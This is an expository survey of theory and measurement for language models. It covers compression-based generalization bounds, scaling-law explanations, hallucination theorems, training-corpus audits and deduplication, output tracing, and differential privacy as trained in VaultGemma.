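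Such a process is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits its total as Hoeffding's limits a sum of independent terms, so the compression bound keeps its form, with $n$ now the number of tokens.

However, the result covers only contexts that occur in the corpus. If the corpus contains "She ordered a cup of tea", the bound covers the model's loss if someone redrew the last word and got "coffee". It doesn't cover the loss on a new document that begins differently. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is often hard to predict, so memorising the one that occurred is not enough. For four GPT-2 models of different sizes, they also estimated the quantity that their theorem limits, and it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is encouraging, but four models is a small sample.

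With so many more examples, much milder compression is enough. The researchers tried several ways of building large matrices from fewer numbers, and the best gave a bound of 7.65 bits for the smallest GPT-2. Rounding the published model's weights after training gave a slightly better bound. For the LLaMA2 models, they used public versions stored at about two bits per weight and a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens.

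| Model | Weights | Proved bound | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 8.50 bits | 15.62 bits |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 10.47 bits | 15.62 bits |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 4.28 bits | 14.97 bits |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 4.52 bits | 14.97 bits |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 6.14 bits | 14.97 bits |

The paper's main table lists 6.39 bits for the largest model, but this appears to be the chat version's result, which the full results give as 6.40.

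These models write good text, and their bounds are well below the loss from random guessing but still far above the measured loss. An ordinary small GPT-2 has a loss of 4.35 bits, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5% (as a geometric mean), while the bound of 7.61 bits guarantees only about 0.5%. For LLaMA2, the compression formula with a range of 15 bits permits a gap of about 1 bit for the smallest model and 3 bits for the largest. The largest model therefore has the worst bound of the three, even though it predicts text best.

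The bounds certify more than simple word statistics. A Markov chain that predicts each token from the previous one has a bound of 10.5 bits on GPT-2's test corpus. Using the two previous tokens worsens its bound to 15.3 bits because the table of counts becomes too long. A GPT-2 restricted to the two previous tokens has a bound of 9.0 bits.

Developers usually train larger models on more text, which changes how the bounds scale. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models with about 20 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, the description length per token stays constant as models grow. They also replaced Azuma's inequality with one that accounts for how much the loss varies. If it varies little, the bound on the gap is roughly proportional to the description length per token rather than to its square root, so a value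 of 0.1 counts as 0.1 instead of 0.32.

In one example of a typical model, rounded to three bits per weight, the gap between loss on new text and training loss is at most about 2.6 bits, compared with a training loss of about 2.9. Larger models lose less accuracy from rounding and their loss varies less, so the bounds get tighter with scale. This partly explains why larger models don't simply overfit.

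### Counting features instead of weights

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, derive a bound without compressing the weights. They fix the model and a sparse autoencoder in advance, then run calibration text through them to see which of the autoencoder's $m$ features become active. The bound depends on the number of ways to choose a pool of $P$ features from those $m$, not on the number of possible models.

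The reported bound for the smallest GPT-2 is 14.84 bits, just below the 15.62 bits for random guessing. The measured loss was about 7.4 bits. With 32,000 tokens of calibration text instead of 200,000, the bound was 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. The reported bounds omit a small allowance for sampling error.

This is weak evidence that sparse features explain generalization. The pool contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features, so it was hardly sparse. About 7 of the 14.84 bits come from an approximation, $P\ln(em/P)$, that greatly overestimates the number of possible pools when $P$ is close to $m$. An exact count, which the theorem allows, lowers the bound to about 9.3 bits. If the pool included every feature, there would be only one possible pool, and the bound would amount to an ordinary test of a fixed model.

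Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that testing a model directly on text kept out of training gives a tighter guarantee than their bound. They used 70,000 sequences of 32 tokens. By Hoeffding's inequality, a direct test on that many independent sequences would understate the model's loss by at most about 0.08 bits, with 95% confidence. Such a test also gives a tighter guarantee than the other bounds, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants to know a model's loss. A generalization bound is useful mainly because it partly explains why fitting the training text also helps with new text.

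### More examples or longer ones

Ordinary generalization bounds don't cover new inputs that are longer than any in the training data. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, proved that two transformers of a certain kind agree on all strings if they agree on every string up to some length $C$. Their theorem gives no guarantee if the training strings are all shorter than $C$, no matter how many training strings there are.

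For example, suppose the task is to recognise strings of a's and b's with at least 15 a's. A learner that sees only 14-letter strings can't distinguish this rule from "always answer no". Among random 15-letter strings, only one in 32,768 has enough a's, but among random 30-letter strings, 57% do. Doubling the length therefore provides as many informative examples as collecting nearly 19,000 times as many 15-letter strings. Beyond 30 letters, extra length helps little, and the number of examples matters more.

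The proof assumes uniformly random letters, numbers of limited precision, no positional encodings, and a task that some transformer of this kind performs perfectly. The guaranteed length is also impractical. For a network with GPT-2's depth, vocabulary and 16-bit numbers, the formulas put $C$ above $10^{47}$ tokens, even if a constant in them is only 1. The true threshold for a given task may be far lower, as it is in the example.

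*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) defines an artificial source of text and proves a bound on error for it, because real text has no known formula. In this source, each token's probability depends on two functions of the preceding tokens. The first represents general rules of language and is the same in all documents, while the second represents the topic and differs between documents.

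A transformer can learn the first function from the whole corpus, but has to infer the second from the current document. The number of documents and their length therefore affect the bound differently. The bound also depends on the architecture and vocabulary size. Kong and colleagues say that their source is not meant to generate text. At any point in a real sentence, most tokens are extremely unlikely, and the source cannot make them so.

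### Truth, safety and further training

Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would cover only average loss on text from the same source. If a false claim is common in that source, a model lowers its loss by predicting it. Rare failures barely change the average, since 15 extra bits of loss on one document in a million would raise it by only 0.000015 bits. A low loss also doesn't mean that a model is a good assistant. LLaMA2's chat versions have slightly worse bounds than the originals (4.54 bits instead of 4.28 for the smallest) because their developers also trained them for conversation.

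Many of the bounds also apply to a compressed or smoothed copy of the model. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) shows how to transfer a bound from a simple substitute to the original. If the substitute is wrong on at most 10% of inputs, and the two models disagree on at most 3%, the original is wrong on at most 13%. Estimating the disagreement requires extra inputs but not their correct answers, which is useful for tasks such as classifying product reviews. It helps less with next-token prediction, because any new text contains the right answers, so researchers can test the original model directly.

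A bound on next-token loss does not apply to the model after further training, but researchers can prove a separate bound for that model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) proved one for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, after further training on tasks whose answers a program can check. Only the change to the weights has to be compact, because the original model is fixed beforehand. They first trained a model without tight limits on its size, then trained a second copy to imitate it using a very compact update.

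In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the resulting bounds on accuracy were 6–11% below the second copy's measured accuracy but above the original model's accuracy. The bounds hold only for new questions from the same distribution as the training questions. The argument also requires the original model to be independent of the training questions, which may not be true if its own training data included them.

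## Mathematical models of text

A generalization bound alone doesn't guarantee a low loss on either the training text or new text. To prove that a learner will succeed, theorists have to assume something about the data. This follows from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the labels of 1,000 of them. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, those 1,000 labels carry no information about the other 24, so any learner will get 12 of those 24 right on average.

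If all sequences of tokens were equally likely, no model could predict the next token better than chance. Real text is far more regular, but its distribution is unknown, so theorists study artificial sources that share some of its regularities. Experimenters also use these sources to generate controlled training data.

### Artificial sources of text

Zipf's law is the simplest regularity. The $r$-th most common word in a text has frequency roughly proportional to $1/r$, so the tenth most common word is about a tenth as frequent as the most common one. Assuming this, theorists can calculate how much of the vocabulary a learner will have seen after a given amount of text. The law is only approximate. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives it from randomly chosen grammars and predicts that the exponent drifts by about 0.1 as word frequency changes by several powers of ten.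 Zipf's law also doesn't describe word order, so a book would fit it equally well if its words were shuffled.

In a Markov chain, each token depends on the one before it (or on a fixed number of previous tokens). A learner can estimate the chain by counting pairs of tokens, and its expected loss after $D$ tokens exceeds the minimum by about $B/D$, where $B$ is a constant. But a short memory causes errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind" and "his mind". A model that uses only the last two words can't tell these prompts apart, so if both are equally common, it is wrong on them at least half the time.

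In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes from step to step and determines the probabilities of the next token. The state could record whether the sentence is about a woman, which would solve this problem. An efficient algorithm computes the exact next-token probabilities, so theorists can compare a trained network with the best possible predictor. However, the state has to hold all the information the model keeps about earlier tokens, and a model with 1,000 possible states can store only about 10 bits. In a typical model of this kind, the correlation between tokens also shrinks exponentially with distance. If it halves every five tokens, it is about 500,000 times weaker at a distance of 100 tokens than at a distance of 5. With the power law that researchers have measured in a collection of short stories, it would be only about 14 times weaker.

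Probabilistic context-free grammars allow longer dependencies. They start from one symbol and repeatedly replace symbols according to rules with fixed probabilities, such as "a sentence becomes a noun phrase and a verb phrase". A rule can apply within its own output, which produces nested clauses. The probability of a sentence follows from the probabilities of the rules. But each replacement does not depend on the surrounding symbols. According to *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024), such rules describe most but not all of the syntax of natural languages. They also don't represent facts about the world.

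The random hierarchy model is a special case that is easier to analyse. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) defines it as a grammar with randomly chosen rules in which every sentence has the same tree shape. Suppose each symbol expands into two symbols at each of three levels, giving sentences of eight tokens. If each level has eight symbols, each symbol has four rules, and no two symbols share an expansion, then 96 rules generate $8 \times 4^7 = 131{,}072$ sentences. A learner that finds the rules therefore needs far fewer examples than one that memorises sentences. It can find them because different expansions of the same symbol tend to occur in the same contexts.

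The 2024 paper did not prove that gradient descent finds these rules. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) has since proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the hierarchy level by level from sentences labelled with their starting symbol. This result covers classification by a convolutional network, not next-token prediction by a transformer. The fixed tree is also unrealistic, though *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) relaxes it by letting each symbol turn into either two or three others, so that sentences with three levels have between 8 and 27 tokens.

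### Scaling laws

Researchers use these sources to explain scaling laws, the empirical formulas for how loss falls as models and corpora grow. A common version comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla models:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The exponents determine how many more weights and how much more text are needed to reduce the loss further. The original study reported $\beta = 0.28$, which means that halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text. A later replication found 0.37, which means about 6.5 times as much.

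The formula has no derivation. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that the formula often fits worse than separate curves for model size and data, and that leaving out $E$ can make an exponent appear less than half its actual size.

One explanation is that a model learns language in discrete units, such as skills or facts, some of which are much more common than others. Suppose the $k$-th most common skill is relevant with a probability proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$. After $D$ examples, the model has usually met the skills with a probability above about $1/D$, which are roughly the first $D^{1/(1+a)}$. The remaining loss is proportional to the total probability of all the others:

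$$\sum_{k > D^{1/(1+a)}} k^{-(1+a)} \;\propto\; D^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

For $a = 0.5$, the exponent is 1/3. The model learns each skill abruptly, but the sum over many skills is a smooth curve. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports this kind of stepwise learning for individual tokens in modern language models, and notes that earlier tests mostly used toy settings. Nobody has a list of a language model's skills and their frequencies, so a theorist can choose $a$ to fit the curve but can't predict it.

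Word frequencies may not be a good substitute for such a list. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) assigned Zipf-distributed frequencies to some rules of the random hierarchy model. These frequencies determined the exponent of the learning curve for classification, but the exponent for next-token prediction depended on the hierarchy.

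### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the data exponent from two measurable statistics. Their idea is that more data lets a model use tokens from further back:

1. The correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls like $n^{-\beta_c}$. In a corpus of $D$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about $D^{-1/2}$.
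2. The model can use only correlations that are stronger than the noise. Its useful context therefore reaches back about $D^{1/(2\beta_c)}$ tokens.
3. A perfect predictor that sees only the last $n$ tokens has an excess loss of about $n^{-\gamma}$ compared with one that sees the whole text.
4. Inserting the useful context from step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to $D^{-\gamma/(2\beta_c)}$.

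For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta_c = 0.88$. With these values, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and reduces the excess loss by about 20%. The predicted exponent is $0.325/1.76 \approx 0.185$ for TinyStories and 0.141 for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed well with the loss curves of small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch.

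This is the most direct link so far between text statistics and a scaling law, but it isn't a proof. Step 4 assumes that the model quickly learns to use the context within its reach well. The researchers found support for this assumption in measurements of their transformers, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks. They also had to estimate $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models, because counting long contexts directly would take too much text. The estimates were similar for several architectures, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. The useful context in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, and nobody has tested the formula on trillions of tokens.

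Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a network of 8,192 points, which is a Markov chain with one token per point. Each point had about 13 neighbours, all equally likely to come next, and nothing in the data followed a power law. The loss still followed one, with an exponent of about 0.75 for dataset size and 1.03 for model size. A power law fitted the loss against dataset size far better than an exponential curve did. This refutes the claim that scaling laws always come from power laws in the data, but the data could still determine the exponents for real text. The paper reports its exponents without deriving them, and simple counting would give an exponent of 1 for dataset size.

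Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and propose that language models have fixed exponents, whatever the details of the text. They argue that softmax slows learning as predictions become confident, so that loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time. If every step uses new text, this gives a data exponent of 1/3. They also argue that part of the loss is inversely proportional to the width $m$ and another part to the number of layers $\ell$. A transformer has $N \approx 12m^2\ell$ weights, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both parts are proportional to $N^{-1/3}$.

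| Theory | Data | Predicted exponent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pairs | Random walks | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | TinyStories | 0.185 ± 0.013 | Intervals overlap the prediction in fits to up to 10 of the first 12 points |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | WikiText | 0.141 ± 0.025 | Intervals overlap the prediction in fits to all 8 points |
| Liu and Gore | Chinchilla's training text | 0.33 | 0.28 (original), 0.37 (replication) |

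The last two theories may describe different situations. Cagnetta and colleagues made the amount of text the limiting factor, while Liu and Gore consider runs limited by the number of training steps. The fitting methods also differ, since Cagnetta and colleagues compare their predictions with the whole loss, without subtracting $E$. This may partly explain their low exponents. The random walks don't refute Liu and Gore's argument, which requires one or a few tokens to be much more likely than the rest. But Barkeshli and colleagues also found a data exponent of about 0.5 for two-layer transformers trained on real web text, which is harder to reconcile with a universal value of 1/3.

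In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could reliably predict the exponents across realistic settings, though they cited Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress. Later papers haven't changed this. Liu and Gore present their theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that the rigorous analyses don't cover transformers or attention. In October, *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derived curves that closely match experiments on real text, but for a model that predicts each token only from the previous one.

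### Identifying a language and generating from it

Some theorems assume almost nothing about text, not even that it follows a probability distribution. In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a learner that knows a list of candidate languages, where a language is a set of strings. An adversary picks one of the languages and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. The learner guesses the language after each string and must eventually settle on the right one.

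Gold proved that this is impossible for some simple lists. For example, using whole numbers instead of strings, let the candidates be "all numbers from $-n$ upwards" for each $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, plus "all whole numbers". The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then reveals −1 and continues upwards from where it stopped until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, the adversary keeps revealing the same language, which the learner never identifies. If the learner makes them all, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, but the learner never settles on "all whole numbers".

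A language model has to produce valid text, but it doesn't have to identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore asked, in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), for a learner that, from some point on, outputs only new strings from the right language. In the example, the learner can output any positive number that the adversary hasn't shown yet. Such a number is valid for every candidate, so the learner never needs to know which one is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that such a learner exists for every countable list of infinite languages.

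But this learner never outputs a negative number, even if half of the language is negative. If −4 is the lowest number seen so far, −5 may or may not be valid. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this trade-off between invalid output and missing part of the language. *Representative Language Generation* (2025) reports that under the strictest definition of full coverage, generating a language is as hard as identifying it, so Gold's impossibility result applies again.

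These results give little indication of how much text a model needs. For a finite list of languages, *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes a guarantee that holds after a fixed number of distinct examples, which depends only on the list. For infinite lists, there may be no fixed limit on the number of examples needed. The theorems also don't show that a transformer trained by gradient descent behaves like the ideal learner, and a "valid" string need not be a true statement.

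### Facts that occur only once

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala addressed false statements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A hallucination, in this literature, is a plausible but false statement from a model. Their argument uses a way of estimating what a corpus lacks. Suppose a source states fact $i$ with probability $p_i$, and a corpus contains $N$ independent statements. The expected share of the corpus made up of facts that occur exactly once is

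$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}.$$

If a corpus consists of $N$ independent statements, each of which states fact $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected probability that the next statement is a fact missing from the corpus is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$. For large $N$, this is almost the same as the expected share of statements in the corpus whose fact occurs only once. That share is therefore a good estimate of how often new facts will come up, known as the Good–Turing estimate.

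Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the corpus's only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of new statements from the same source will then concern people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. A base model, trained only to predict the next token, learns to state such birthdays about as often as the source does. It has no information about the dates, so each guess has a 1/365 chance of being right. About $0.2 \times 364/365$, or 19.9%, of all the birthdays it states are therefore wrong. The 20% refers to statements, not people, since a famous person's birthday may occur thousands of times.

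Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved a version that includes prompts and the answer "I don't know". If each question has 364 wrong answers and the right ones follow no pattern, then with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know". For $s = 20\%$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 18% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with a million. With 10,000 examples it is negative, and therefore vacuous.

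The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/364 and how often the source gives those same answers. If $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of these answers by a common factor and rescaling the rest would lower the training loss. Next-token training therefore tends to make $\delta$ small, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

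### What "inevitable" means

A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration. Suppose it states the birthdays it has learned and otherwise answers "I don't know". All its answers then have a high probability, but they make up only 80% of the source's answers in the example, so $\delta$ is 20%. The bound falls below zero, and the model makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers questions only from a database or with a calculator, and declines all others, never hallucinates, although it is much less useful than a chatbot.

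Public statements about the theorem can sound contradictory even when they all fit it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Vempala as saying that hallucinations are inevitable "because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible because Vempala's includes the condition that the model is calibrated.

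The theorem also covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model can calculate a sum it has never seen, but no rule gives the year a novel was published. The example also doesn't cover a model that looks up the year, because the answer is then in its prompt.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the original framework has no independent notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if the source could produce it, and all statements missing from the corpus are equally likely to be facts. They proved that if this holds and facts are rare among possible statements, a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, sometimes hallucinate, even if it isn't calibrated. More data alone doesn't prevent this.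 But a real model often has a good basis for rating one new statement as more plausible than another, so the result doesn't show that all new text is unreliable.

Other inevitability theorems rely on computability. For any program that must answer every question, someone can define a set of right answers that differs from the program's answers. This proves that no program can answer every question correctly, but not that a program has to make false statements, because it could decline to answer.

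In practice, developers may discourage models from declining to answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) observes that most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but can't lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

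If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above 75%. Researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and tested four models from 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often when the penalty for errors was larger. But with penalties equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Their scores improved when they answered each question twice and declined if the answers were inconsistent.

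## What can be proved or measured about a real corpus

Theorems about artificial sources of text depend on assumptions about language, but some facts about a real corpus don't, because a corpus is a finite file. Anyone who has the file can count exactly how many documents contain a given sentence. In practice, though, the file may hold trillions of tokens, and many interesting properties, such as whether a machine wrote a page, have no exact test. Most companies also keep their corpora secret, so nearly all the figures below come from open ones.

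### What audits found

C4 is a web corpus used to train several early language models. Its makers took one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filtered its 1.4 trillion tokens down to 156 billion. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the website contributing the most text was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so many of these texts were probably machine translations.

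C4 also contained questions from tests used to evaluate models. For one test, the corpus contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions about them, so the measured overlap depends on which part of the test one searches for. Another problem was a filter that deleted every page containing a blocklisted word. It removed 42 billion tokens, about a fifth of what the other filters had left, and disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people.

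In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) compared ten corpora. About half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus of a trillion tokens, were exact duplicates. Another corpus contained 1.8 million copies of a notice about registering to log in. The largest, mC4-en, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers, although only 66% of the phone numbers checked by hand were genuine. Most of the 82 tests the researchers looked for were absent, but RedPajama contained every question from one of them.

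Newer corpora are larger and cleaner. *SwaFlow* (2026) retokenised the corpus behind Olmo 3 and reports that 76% of it comes from Common Crawl, 14% from scientific PDFs, 7% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia. Its makers marked repeated passages for removal in 14.3% of the web documents, but these passages account for only 1.6% of the text. A duplication figure therefore means little unless the unit, document or passage, is stated.

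No theory determines which filters are best, so developers experiment. Ettinger and colleagues made a 150-billion-token version of the Olmo 3 mix for such experiments. An audit can show what a filter removed, but finding out how the removal changed the model requires training another model.

### Why some counts are only lower bounds

A program can easily find exact duplicates by reducing each document to a short code, called a hash, and looking for repeated codes. Changing one character changes the hash, so this method misses near-duplicates. To find those, a program can list the five-word phrases in each document and calculate, for each pair of documents, the share $J$ of their combined phrases that appear in both. For a billion documents, this would take about $5 \times 10^{17}$ comparisons.

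A method called MinHash avoids most of them. It assigns every phrase a random number and keeps each document's lowest-numbered phrase. Two documents keep the same phrase with probability $J$, because the lowest-numbered phrase on either list is equally likely to be any of them, and the documents agree only if it is on both lists. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of old Polish texts, repeats this 64 times in eight groups of eight. The program then compares two documents only if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

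$$1-(1-J^8)^8.$$

This is 99% for $J = 0.9$, 77% for $J = 0.8$ and only 3% for $J = 0.5$. The method found that duplicates made up 0.225% of the corpus, but the true share must be higher. For example, two editions of a book may share few five-word phrases if one is a clean transcription and the other a faulty scan. False positives also occur. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is designed primarily to be fast and to find most duplicates, even though this means deleting some documents that are not duplicates.

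Searches for test questions have the same weakness. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for shared 13-word sequences in samples from four corpora, and for nine of twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the samples held at most a million documents each. A question that occurs once in a billion documents has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in a sample of that size. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) adds that a search for matching text can miss a translated test question, which can still raise a model's score.

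For AI-written text, even the individual labels are uncertain. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the true share of AI-written pages is $p$, the detector flags $0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$ of all pages, so a flagged share of 25% corresponds to a true share of 23.5%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate correction, with error rates that vary by language, text length and type of site. It estimates the rate of false alarms mainly from pages collected before 2022, when there was little AI text.

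By one estimate, about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimated share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected, so the share in a training corpus depends on which sites its filters keep.

Outsiders can only guess what a secret corpus contains. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) describes how users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex found Chinese gambling phrases in its output. Researchers have linked such phrases in models' vocabularies to spam in the training text, but they can't check this without the corpus.

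### Matching an output to the training text

When the corpus is open, a program can search it for the exact words of a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for Ai2's earlier Olmo models, whose training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It uses a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Comparing a phrase with the middle entry rules out half the list, and repeating this about 42 times is enough to search 4.6 trillion positions.

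For each starting point in the answer, the program looks up where the rest of the answer would fall in this list. The longest match must be next to that place, so one lookup finds it. The program then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents that contain them. Processing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

A match proves that the words occur in the corpus. In one example, a sentence about Seattle's Space Needle matched several documents, which the user could open to judge whether the claim was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the output. The model might have written the same sentence without those documents, or might have learned the fact from pages that word it differently.

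Exact matching also misses text that has been changed in simple ways. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on seven-token snippets, which rarely contained a renamed variable, but did much worse than a competing method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

### A guarantee that needs no model of text

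Memorisation here means that a model can reproduce part of its training text, which is a problem if the text is private. A corpus search shows what text a model could have memorised, but not whether it did. Differential privacy limits the risk of memorisation with a guarantee that holds for every possible corpus, so it needs no assumptions about language.

Let $M$ be a training procedure, including its random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two corpora that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

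$$P(M(D)\in S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta.$$

$S$ could be the set of all trained weights from which a given attack extracts a given phone number, so the guarantee covers every attack on the finished model, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

To achieve this, developers change the gradient step. They compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in a batch of $B$ records, shorten any gradient that is longer than a limit $C$, and add random noise:

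$$\tilde g = \frac1B\left(\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)+\sigma C z\right).$$

Here $z$ is a list of independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight. Shortening the gradients ensures no record can change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all training steps.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. A record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, $\varepsilon$ is at most 2, and $\delta$ is at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Suppose an attack would have a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a phone number if the training sequence containing it were blank. With the sequence included, the chance is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ in a million, plus $\delta$.

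The noise makes training take more compute. VaultGemma used $\sigma = 0.614$, so with a billion weights the noise has a total length of about $0.614 \times \sqrt{10^9} \approx 19{,}000$ times $C$. The gradients from a batch of 500 sequences can add up to at most $500C$. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, whose gradients can add up to far more than the noise if they point in similar directions.

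Even so, the model is much weaker than Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size without this protection. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

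Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. VaultGemma's free-form writing is also less factual than Gemma 3 1B's. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the average factuality score on AI topics was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B and 27.7% for the largest GPT-2.

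Google also tested for memorisation by giving each model 50 tokens from the training text and checking whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did so in about a million attempts, even approximately, while all the other Gemma models sometimes did. The proof applies to every sequence, but this test would be weak evidence on its own. A million attempts can't rule out a memorisation rate of 3 in a million, which would mean tens of thousands of memorised sequences in a corpus of 13 trillion tokens.

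### Facts that occur in several records

The guarantee protects a record, not a fact. Suppose $k$ records contain the same phone number. Blanking them one at a time and applying the definition at each step gives

$$P(M(D)\in S) \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,P(M(D_k)\in S)+\delta\left(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $D_k$ is the corpus with all $k$ records blank. The phone number is therefore protected only at a level of about $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, two copies raise the factor from 7.4 to 55, and seven copies raise it to 1.2 million. For an attack that would otherwise succeed one time in a million, the bound is then above 1 and therefore vacuous. A closer analysis of the noise might give a better bound for seven copies, but the protection would still weaken with every copy.

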